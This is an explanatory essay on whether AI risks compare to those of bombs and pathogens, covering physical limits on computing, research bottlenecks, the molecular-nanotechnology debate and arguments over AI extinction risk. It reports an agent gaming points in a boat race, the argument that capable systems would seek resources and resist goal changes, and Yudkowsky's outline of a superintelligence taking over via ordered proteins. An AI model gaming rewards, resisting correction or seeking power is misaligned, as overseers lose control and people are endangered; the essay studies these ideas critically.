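# Are AI risks comparable to those of physical technologies, and is the concern about AI safety overstated?

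## What is in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human intelligence, such as writing, programming or planning. AI safety is the effort to keep such software from causing harm, whether someone misuses it or it fails. People had argued for years about how much harm AI could do before the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30, 2023. In it, hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures declared that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, alongside other dangers to whole societies, like nuclear war and pandemics.

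The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable systems. No leader of Meta signed. The sentence they signed gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. Read strictly, it ranks priorities and leaves the size of the dangers open. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". People have since argued with both versions, often without noticing which one they were disputing.

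Sceptics reply that a computer program, unlike a bomb or a virus, cannot explode or infect anyone. An essay in Fortune (2023) acknowledged that criminals were already using cloned voices for fraud and that biased software was helping to decide who got loans, but it called these problems "hardly cataclysmic" and argued that AI did not pose a risk on the scale of pandemics or nuclear weapons. *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026) quotes a similar view from Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Asked to choose between an AI that escapes a laboratory and kills millions and a virus that does the same, he said he worries about the virus.

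### Two claims

The question combines two claims. The first is that the risks of AI are comparable, in kind or in size, to those of physical technologies such as weapons, engineered pathogens or aircraft. The second is that current concern about AI safety exceeds what the evidence supports. Judging the first claim requires studying how the harms arise and what their consequences are, while judging the second also requires knowing how worried people are, what exactly they fear and what they want done about it.

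The 2023 signatories accept the comparison and think the concern is justified, while Etzioni rejects both. Many writers hold a mixed position. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying, is just as critical of AI doom-saying. But it predicts that new risks will look much like old ones, and it accepts that software can do terrible damage without any will of its own. A commentator at GZERO Media likewise foresees "crisis risks" from AI that could cost lives, but calls AI executives' rhetoric exaggerated, partly because their companies are preparing to sell shares.

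Others reject the comparison but are still concerned about AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, argues that likening AI to a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple and risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race, but it also says that advances in AI clearly demand urgent policy. Someone might also reject the comparison because it understates the danger of AI, since a bomb does not make plans or resist the people who try to defuse it.

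So the claim that AI is not a bomb, even where it is true, does not settle how much concern is due, and evidence that executives exaggerate does not settle what their software can do. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why flying frightens them more than driving does. This could explain why people fear AI too much, if they do, but it cannot establish that they do, since people also fear new things that turn out to be dangerous.

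### Hazard, capability and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm, however unlikely the harm is. A capability is something a system can do when given a task, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. These definitions are close to those in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare.

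Take a car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour. That is a capability, and the car keeps it while it stands in a locked garage. The car is also a hazard, because a heavy object that can move at such a speed could kill someone. How large the risk is depends on things the manufacturer's brochure does not list: who drives, how fast, on what road, past how many people. PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a United Nations reference page on disasters, gives a formula for this:

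Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Exposure here is the number of people near the road, and vulnerability is how badly a collision would hurt them. A crash barrier lowers the risk without changing the engine.

Much of the evidence about AI concerns capability, such as whether a system can find a flaw in a piece of software or answer a hard question about a pathogen. Judging the risk also requires knowing who would use the system, what else they would need and what defences they would face. Sceptics are often right that a laboratory test does not prove danger, but the gap between capability and danger may still be small.

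How to weigh the severity of extinction is also disputed. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected loss of eight million lives, the same as a disaster certain to kill eight million. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes the standard objection that once extinction enters the calculation, almost any sacrifice to prevent it becomes tolerable. The multiplication is valid, but the result is only as reliable as the probability used, which may be a guess.

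It also matters whether people mean catastrophe or extinction. A catastrophe causes mass deaths or very large economic loss but does not end humanity. Extinction is the death of every human being. The two are further apart than the words suggest. A plague that killed 99% of people would be the worst event in history, but about 80 million people would survive it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that both sides blur this distinction. Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on extinction, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Bengio, on the other side, did the same with "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential". "Existential" is especially ambiguous because philosophers such as Toby Ord also apply it to a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia, both of which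 people could survive. Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving the word for extinction, since that is what most of the public debate is about. The distinction matters in practice because even a good argument that AI could not kill everyone does not show that it could not kill ten million people.

### Four grades of claim

"AI could do this" can mean at least four things. An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if it also breaks no natural law. It is practically achievable if someone, or some system, could bring it about with the materials, money, skill and time within reach. This depends on bottlenecks, which are practical constraints, such as slow experiments or scarce materials, that more thinking does not remove quickly. An event is likely if it will probably happen within some stated period. Each of these claims is stronger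 than the one before and needs more evidence.

Some fears can be ruled out at an early stage. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, wondered whether an explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air and burn the atmosphere. The idea was logically consistent, but Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, so the event was physically impossible. The first test went ahead in 1945.

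Other feared outcomes are physically possible but not achievable in practice. Broad and Metz repeat an old claim that a single gallon of anthrax, suitably distributed, could end human life. Even if a gallon holds enough lethal doses to make this physically possible, nobody has a way to deliver one to every person on Earth. A state might well manage an anthrax attack on a single enemy, however. The prospect of retaliation makes such an attack less likely, but no less achievable.

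People seldom make clear how strong a claim about AI is meant to be. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised the possibility that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI systems could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. This claim needs little support if it means only that such a takeover is physically possible, much more if it means that AI systems will be capable of one within that time, and more still if it is a forecast that one will happen.

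Some researchers do specify in advance what kind of claim they are testing. A team at RAND, an American policy research institute, asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. One member reported in Scientific American that it would be very hard, though not completely out of the question. This finding concerns whether an AI could succeed, so it does not provide a probability that one will.

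An estimate of likelihood also needs a timeframe. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that the danger is real in principle but argues that it is too distant to be urgent. That judgement relied on signs that AI progress had slowed, and the slowdown did not last.

### What kind of software, and by what route

Most current AI consists of neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that a computer adjusts as it processes large amounts of data. Nobody writes the rules by hand, and developers often cannot predict what a new network will be able to do. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model alone only turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph or a piece of code. An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a web browser or the ability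 to run programs, that carries out many steps towards a goal on its own. An agent told to repair a faulty program reads the code, runs it, examines the error, changes a line and tries again, and it may hand part of the job to other agents. This difference matters for the claim that AI is "only software", because an agent can do things like delete a file itself, while a model that gives bad advice needs a person to act on it.

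AI can lead to harm in three ways. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, from a fraudster who clones a voice to a group that wants help with a biological weapon. The danger of misuse depends on what the user wants and how much the AI adds to what they could have done without it.

In an accident nobody intends the harm, and people can still correct or switch off the system that caused it. Bengio and colleagues list invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice among the failures of current systems. They worry more about agents, because people have less chance to intervene before agents cause harm.

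Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument for taking it seriously:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then could not eat.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains resources, so a capable system will tend to pursue both, whatever its goal.
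3. A system that can improve its own abilities may come to exceed human ones quickly.
4. When people notice that the goal was wrong and try to change it, the system will resist.
5. If by then it is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, the people will lose.

Experiments support the first step. Developers once trained an agent to collect points in a computer boat race, assuming that points would lead to winning, but the agent learned to go round in circles collecting points instead. Most of the disagreement is about the later steps. Bengio and colleagues, on evidence from before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant respects. Agents have since acted outside their instructions in ways that alarmed many people, but as long as a company can shut such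 agents off, these episodes count as accidents under the definitions used here. Bengio and colleagues classify the risks a little differently, grouping accidents and loss of control under "malfunctions" and adding a class of systemic risks, such as lost jobs, that has little relevance to a comparison with bombs and viruses.

### The camps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Hinton, Bengio and many researchers inside the companies are less certain of disaster but think it likely enough that action is needed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimates about a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade; people call this kind of personal estimate p(doom). Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, want new safeguards and a slower pace while they continue to build AI.

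Etzioni and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, believe that the kind of AI people fear is still far away. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually and that people can govern as they have governed others. Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, both AI researchers, object that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is doing now. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI carries many real risks but thinks that constantly focusing on the end of the world has made matters worse. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry has imposed the whole story of destruction on everybody else. The Trump administration considers losing the AI race to China the greater danger.

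## What physical law and other limits rule out

People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe often appeal to physics. However clever a machine becomes, they say, it cannot outrun light or get energy from nothing. Set out by premises, the argument is:

1. An AI is a physical system. It runs on chips that take up space, draw power and give off heat.
2. Natural law limits what any physical system can do.
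3. The outcomes that people fear from AI exceed those limits.
4. Therefore the fears are unfounded.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. Even Yudkowsky, whose *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, grants there that theoretical limits exist on how much any mind can learn from a given amount of evidence, though he thinks they are very high.

The argument therefore depends on the claim that the feared outcomes exceed the limits. That claim can be false even though the limits are real and strict, because harm can occur within them. For example, cars can't go faster than light, but they kill people at far lower speeds.

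### Four limits on computing

Erasing information costs energy. A bit is one unit of information, a 0 or a 1, and to erase it is to set it to 0 whatever it was before. Two different pasts then lead to the same present, and thermodynamics requires the lost distinction to reappear as heat in the surroundings. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy this takes:

E = kT ln 2

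Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A data centre that draws 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, could therefore in principle erase about 3 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. The physicist Dan Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of an Nvidia server with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, that draws about 10 kilowatts. Each GPU can do around 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second, so each calculation uses a little over 10⁻¹² joules, some 400 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. That ratio overstates the waste, since one calculation erases many bits. But even if it erases a thousand, the chip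 uses about 400,000 times the minimum. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasure, so a machine that erased no information could in theory use even less energy.

In the 1960s, the mathematician Hans Bremermann derived a limit on how fast a computer can process information. Quantum theory ties the rate at which a system can change to its energy, and Einstein's E = mc² gives the most energy a mass can hold. The resulting limit is c²/h, where h is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of computer. Roberts's 130-kilogram server runs more than 10³⁰ times slower than this limit allows.

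Physical law also limits how much information an object can store. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that a sphere of radius R metres and mass m kilograms can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴³ × m × R bits. For a ball with the server's mass and volume, the limit is about 10⁴⁵ bits, while the memory on the server's eight GPUs holds about 5 × 10¹² bits.

Signal delay is the only one of the four limits that engineers already run into. Nothing travels faster than light, and as Roberts points out, the typical distance between chips grows with the square root of a data centre's floor area. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, during which a chip running at two billion cycles a second completes more than 6,000 cycles. If a machine were spread over the whole planet, a signal would take at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the surface. That is very slow for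 a chip, but it is about a third of the 200 milliseconds or so that a person needs to react to a flash of light.

These limits don't come close to ruling out a machine more intelligent than people. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physical law permits human intelligence at that power, and nobody has found a reason to think evolution reached the best possible design. The 946-megawatt data centre has enough power for about 47 million brains.

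### How many chips make a black hole

Roberts wrote his essay against people who imagine an AI with unbounded computing power. He complains that extreme scenarios are based on what is logically possible, without regard for what is physically possible. To show that computing power has a limit, he asks how many servers anyone could put in one place before they collapsed into a black hole.

A mass M becomes a black hole when it fits inside the radius

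R = 2GM/c²

where G is Newton's gravitational constant and c the speed of light. Now pack N servers, each of mass m and volume v, into a ball. The mass of the ball is Nm, so doubling the servers doubles it. The radius is (3Nv/4π)^(1/3), which grows only with the cube root of N. The mass therefore catches up with the radius sooner or later, however light the servers are. Setting the two radii equal and solving for N gives

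N = [(3v/4π)^(1/3) × c² / 2Gm]^(3/2)

Roberts's server has a mass of 130 kilograms and a volume of 0.15 cubic metres, so it is slightly less dense than water. N is therefore about 2.2 × 10³⁶ servers, or roughly 2 × 10³⁷ GPUs. The ball would have the mass of about 150 million suns and, if centred on the Sun, would extend well past the orbit of Mars, though in reality it would crush itself under its own weight long before reaching that size. OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, on about 10⁴ GPUs. Turning the entire Earth into servers would yield about 4 × 10²³ GPUs, which is below the limit by a factor of about 50 trillion.

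Money and electricity would run out much sooner. Roberts estimates that a million of these servers would cost around $500 billion and need as much power as New York City at its summer peak, not counting cooling. He also expects engineers can shrink silicon transistors only about fourfold more before heat starts to cause errors. Other materials or better designs may shift these bottlenecks, though.

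Roberts acknowledges that the black hole limit settles little. He takes several powers that people attribute to a boundless AI and asks whether any of them would be impossible with 10³⁶ GPUs but possible with 10³⁷. Answering questions from the whole of human knowledge and making scientific discoveries clearly do not need that many, since people do science with no GPUs. He says he does not know whether the same is true of building artificial life over the internet, or of simulating a person so exactly that the simulation could not tell the difference. He concludes that physical limits matter to someone who thinks of AI as a god, but probably do not matter in practice to someone who thinks of it as a technology, even an extremely powerful one. Physics rules out the most extreme imagined risks, and the outcomes that remain are "limited, but not any less crucial".

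The same goes for an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one. Roberts is right that this has to stop somewhere, but safety depends on whether it stops before people lose control, and a limit of 10³⁷ GPUs has no bearing on that.

### Problems that more thinking does not solve

Some limits come from mathematics. A delivery driver who wants the shortest round trip through 25 stops has about 3 × 10²³ possible routes to choose from. A computer that checked a billion routes every second would need almost ten million years to check them all. Adding one more stop multiplies the work by 25, so a computer 25 times faster could handle only one more stop in the same time.

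A better method does help. Mathematicians have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of stops by ruling out huge families of routes at once, and delivery companies accept a route that is a few per cent too long. Most specialists believe that no fast method exists for every case, but nobody has proved it. So a problem's general difficulty is a poor guide to whether someone can solve a particular case well enough.

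Such limits protect people most directly through ciphers. A cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Even if a computer at room temperature erased only one bit for each key it tried, Landauer's bound implies that trying them all would require at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, about two billion times the energy in the Sun's mass. That rules out trying every key on an ordinary computer, but the cipher could still have a flaw that nobody has noticed.

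No amount of intelligence can decipher a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the intercepted text alone. This cipher adds to each letter of the message a random letter from a key that is as long as the message, and the users destroy the key after one use. An eavesdropper who intercepts XQPFB can find one key that turns it into FLEET and another that turns it into ALONE, but the intercepted text contains no information about which message was sent.

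Soviet spies and diplomats encrypted messages with one-time pads in the 1940s, but American codebreakers in the VENONA project read all or part of about 3,000 of them. Under wartime pressure, the Soviet manufacturer had printed some pages of key twice. When two messages use the same page, subtracting one from the other cancels the key and leaves two ordinary texts mixed together, which codebreakers can separate. The proof that the cipher was unbreakable was correct, but it assumed that each page of key would be used only once. An AI that could not break a cipher might similarly get around it by stealing the key or persuading a clerk to hand it over.

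Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system small errors grow by a constant factor at each step. Picture a ball bouncing among round posts, as in a pinball machine, and suppose that each bounce multiplies any error in its predicted position by five. After n bounces the error has grown by 5ⁿ. Someone who measures the starting position a million times more precisely gains only as many extra bounces as it takes for 5ⁿ to reach a million:

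n = ln(1,000,000) / ln 5 ≈ 8.6

That is fewer than nine. If the first measurement was accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, the better one is accurate to about a hundredth of the width of an atom, which leaves little to improve.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks that AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people do. If this kind of limit is common, she suggests, even an AI could carry out schemes only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty made planning unworkable. This is a reason to doubt scenarios in which a superintelligence starts a war by nudging a few people ten years earlier, but not plans that need no long forecast. A driver who cannot predict the traffic an hour ahead can still get home by watching the road and correcting, and someone who releases a contagious virus can cause harm without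 knowing who will catch it.

### What does intelligence add?

Physical limits lie far off, but bottlenecks are much closer, and they give the sceptic a better argument. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the benefits of AI, borrows a notion from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots are no use. In the same way he asks what would run short if intelligence were plentiful, and he lists five things:

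- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the last one.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Chaotic systems defeat prediction, however clever the predictor.
- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and habits slow things down.
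- **Physical law.** Light has a top speed, and erasing a bit has a minimum cost.

Amodei therefore thinks that even what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not transform the world in days. He also rejects the opposite view, that greater intelligence would add very little. He thinks a handful of discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that many of them could have been made sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes. He guesses that AI could speed up such discoveries tenfold or more. Greater intelligence would also make it possible to work around some of the other shortages over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what once required live animals.

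Some of the limits on Amodei's list constrain only people who follow the rules. Trials and regulatory approval delay a company that wants to sell a drug, but not someone who wants to spread a disease. Amodei himself notes that an AI that did not share human aims would not respect the human constraints. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says the same level of AI makes him worry about civilisation. The physical delays are more dependable, but they may be less fixed than they look. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong doubts that anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get round most of these bottlenecks.

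Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts numbers on the delay that comes from experiments. In his model an agent improves its abilities by testing ideas one at a time. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the ideas are any good. Its chance of testing a good idea is then β + (1 − β)r, and the advantage of a clever agent over a duller one is the ratio of their chances:

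M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

If β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.1 and one idea in ten is good, the clever agent finds good ideas 4.8 times as fast. With the same β values, its advantage approaches a factor of nine as good ideas become rarer, but never exceeds it. If every idea is good, it has no advantage.

In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test was slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when tests were quick, as on a computer. These figures illustrate an assumption more than they support it, because Luuk fixes the time per test in advance, whatever the agent's intelligence, which guarantees a minimum time that intelligence cannot reduce. The simulations also leave out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. A real researcher might design one experiment that replaces ten, or run a thousand at once.

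The exceptions Luuk allows are more informative than the simulation because they match several of the fears people have. When everything happens on computers, tests are quick and escalation can be quick too. Nor does anyone have to discover anything new to cause a catastrophe if a machine capable of it already exists and only permissions restrict its use. In both cases, Luuk relies on approvals, delays and physical keys. In his digital scenario, adding such checkpoints cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

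Grace goes further than Amodei or Luuk and doubts that power comes from intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an ordinary person in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is better off because he inherits what millions of other people worked out. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, perhaps the most brilliant mathematician of the age. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule over them. People with an IQ of 130 earn only some $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. An AI might also lack money, legal rights, allies and anyone's trust.

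These are good reasons to doubt that one AI, somewhat cleverer than any person, could overpower everyone, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that a large number of AIs could. Unlike a person, a model can be copied, and a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Amodei imagines millions, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. Grace accepts that the AIs' combined capability matters. She writes that AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another, the same advantages Bob has over Alice. She concludes that extinction from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly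 likely.

### The dispute over molecular machines

Molecular nanotechnology is the hardest case for the argument from physics, because experts have disagreed for decades about whether physical law forbids it. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build objects piece by piece by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler, so the number of assemblers could keep doubling.

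Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought this physically impossible. *Drexler Smalley Debate*, the record of their exchange in Chemical & Engineering News (2003), names his two objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that the machine's fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so not enough fingers would fit around a single reaction. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

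Drexler replied, in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, that his assemblers had no such fingers and did not need them. Living cells contain enzymes, which speed up particular reactions, and ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and neither grips individual atoms. According to the Foresight Institute, which has long promoted Drexler's ideas, Smalley then agreed that an assembler could use something like enzymes or ribosomes. But enzymes work in water, he argued, which rules out most of the hard materials that Drexler wanted to build with. By the end, Smalley had moved from arguing that such machines were impossible to the much narrower, though still important, objection that they could not make certain things in a certain way.

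Yudkowsky took up the idea to explain how a superintelligence might kill everyone. In his scenario, it gains access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a simple factory too small to see. The factory builds what he calls "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight and copy themselves from the elements in the air. They spread round the world on the wind, enter people's blood and all strike at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound, because a superintelligence might well find something better. He also recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the shapes proteins fold into, and that they asked less often after Google DeepMind's AI AlphaFold 2 largely did so.

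*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the science behind this scenario. The nearest real research came from a small group that formed in the early 2000s to build a factory of Drexler's kind out of diamond-like materials, and planned to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. Nearly all of its work was theoretical. One typical paper simulated a first step, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then releases them. The pair bonds readily to the surface, but the release is difficult because, when the tool pulls away, it takes less energy for the atoms to come with it than to stay behind. The simulated placement failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon one. A later paper from the same group claimed that the germanium tip works reliably after all, which titotal finds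 odd. The tools would also have tended to fuse with one another.

Only one laboratory tried any of this in practice. Philip Moriarty and his colleagues at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. They needed clear images to check whether an atom had landed in the right place, so they switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and had more success. Moriarty told titotal that in the 33 years since researchers first moved single atoms, nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure that way.

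From this, titotal concludes that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate, if they are possible at all. Optimists in the field also have a poor record. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010. Yet titotal does not claim to have found a law of nature that forbids it. *Grey goo is unlikely* does raise physical objections to tiny self-copying machines, but it too deals mostly with obstacles that engineers might overcome. One is that a machine needing a rare element could not multiply in the open, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

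Readers objected that slow progress by a few underfunded humans shows little about what a million superintelligences could do. One of them gave about a 50 per cent chance that such a population could build some very powerful kind of nanofactory within a few years, but admitted that the figure was a wild guess. In reply, titotal argued that experiments would still set the pace. An AI that relied on human laboratories would have to work at human speed, and to work without people it would first need them to build it an automated laboratory. The reader thought such a laboratory might take a year or two to build with a cooperative nation's help. Calculations from physical law do not settle this disagreement, which is about how many experiments a nanofactory would take and how fast anyone could do them.

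The failure of this one method should make the general warning at least slightly less credible. A reader of the same LessWrong post, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, told a story about Alice, who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, she says that the ship will hit a sandbank. She may still be right, but her listeners should trust her a little less. Another reader answered that Alice had really been warning of a saboteur on board, and that the boilers were only an example of what he might do. That is a fair description of Yudkowsky's reasoning, but the first reader's point still holds when the doubtful example was offered as the clearest illustration of the danger. Nobody has reached even the first step of the technology that Yudkowsky calls a lower bound. Biology provides a lower bound that certainly exists,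 since algae already run on sunlight and copy themselves out of air and water, and some bacteria already kill people.

### The night they did not burn the sky

Physicists once ruled out a feared catastrophe of this size. In 1942, scientists wondered whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere through a specific reaction. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if a bomb made it hot enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the air around them and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

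Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, after the first explosions. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would radiate energy away. Where they did not know how readily the nuclei would react, they assumed a value that made ignition more likely. At every temperature, the air still lost energy faster than it gained it, so any fusion reaction would die out. Even so, they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were thin.

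That caution was sensible, because even excellent physicists can leave something out of a calculation. In 1954 Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, released about two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The calculation about the atmosphere was trustworthy because it was simple. It involved a single mechanism, physicists could put an upper limit on that mechanism's strength, and the result held even with pessimistic numbers.

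Nobody can use physical law to rule out AI risk as a whole, because the concern is not about a single mechanism. Showing that diamond-like robots cannot work would not rule out harm through viruses, computer networks or existing weapons. Unlike a nuclear reaction, a person can try another method when the first one fails, and perhaps an AI could too.

### Which catastrophes would need new physics?

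The premise that feared outcomes exceed physical limits fares very differently depending on the outcome:

| Feared outcome | What it would need | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| An AI of unlimited intelligence | Unlimited computing power | Natural law |
| Reading messages under a correctly used one-time pad | Information that the messages do not contain | Mathematics |
| Steering history by exact forecasts years ahead | Precise prediction of chaotic systems | Chaos |
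| Self-copying machines superior to living cells | Technology that nobody has demonstrated | Long experiments, and possibly chemistry |
| A man-made pandemic | A pathogen, a laboratory and skill | Materials, testing, public-health defences |
| Large-scale failure of computer networks | Flaws in existing software | Defenders, backups, manual controls |
| Nuclear war | Warheads that already exist | The people and procedures that control them |

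Only the first three run into a limit that no engineering could overcome, and few of the people who worry about AI base their concern on them. The *Statement on AI Risk* compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and physics rules out neither. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, so a pandemic on that scale is physically possible, and an AI that helped cause another would not need to break any law of nature.

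The RAND team looked for ways an AI could kill everyone and found that extinction is harder to cause than a catastrophe. More of the routes to extinction may turn out to be impossible, but the obstacles would be distance, scarcity and the difficulty of killing scattered survivors, which have to be examined separately for each route.

A weaker but more defensible sceptical argument is that slow experiments, scarce materials and people who fight back would keep an AI from achieving the feared outcomes within a stated number of years, even if physical law allows them. This may well be true of some dangers, and for molecular machines it is the most reasonable view of the next decade. But it depends on laboratories, networks and institutions, which change, so anyone who relies on it has to keep checking whether it still holds.

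## How software could cause physical harm, and whether it could kill everyone

Slow experiments, scarce materials and people who fight back are obstacles outside the computer. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has studied information technology for four decades, argues that an AI could not overcome them through intelligence alone. In the Journal of Cyber Policy in December 2025, he attributed the belief that AI threatens human existence to three fallacies.

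The first is limitless generality, the assumption that a machine could become good at everything. Mueller objects that researchers do not agree on what general intelligence is, since some mean a machine that matches people and others mean one that surpasses them. The second is that machines will have human-like motives, such as a wish to survive or to rule. In his view, an AI only pursues goals that people gave it or trained into it. He blames faulty scoring rules for the boat-race AI that went round in circles. In Georgia Tech's summary of the paper, he says that when a machine does something wrong, "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem".

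That was true of the boat race, where the developers could see the boat circling and the program could not stop them from changing how it was scored. But people who fear loss of control are worried about a system that hides the fault or prevents people from fixing it. Whether the goal is really the system's own makes little difference to them, because a system can do harm without having motives, as a guided missile does.

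Mueller's third fallacy is omnipotence, the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine could do anything. His argument against it runs as follows:

1. An AI can harm people physically only through effectors. An effector is whatever lets an information system act on the physical world: a machine, a weapon or a person who follows its instructions.
2. The AI and its effectors need electricity, spare parts and other supplies, which people now provide.
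3. To threaten humanity as a whole, the AI would also need control of the social systems, such as armies and governments, that people would use to stop it.
4. Intelligence alone provides none of these things.
5. Nobody has explained how an AI would get them.
6. Therefore there is no good reason to believe that a superintelligence would threaten humanity's existence.

Mueller also appeals to the physical limits on computing, but these are too distant to support his argument much. His list of necessities is a better argument, since a data centre cannot replace its own broken fans. The third premise is too strong, though, because causing damage takes less control than ruling does.

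People on both sides support the fifth premise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. The article points out that when Elon Musk promises to put people on Mars within a few years, anyone can ask whether his company has a lander, which it does not. There is less to check in predictions of extinction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought its work too dangerous, admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

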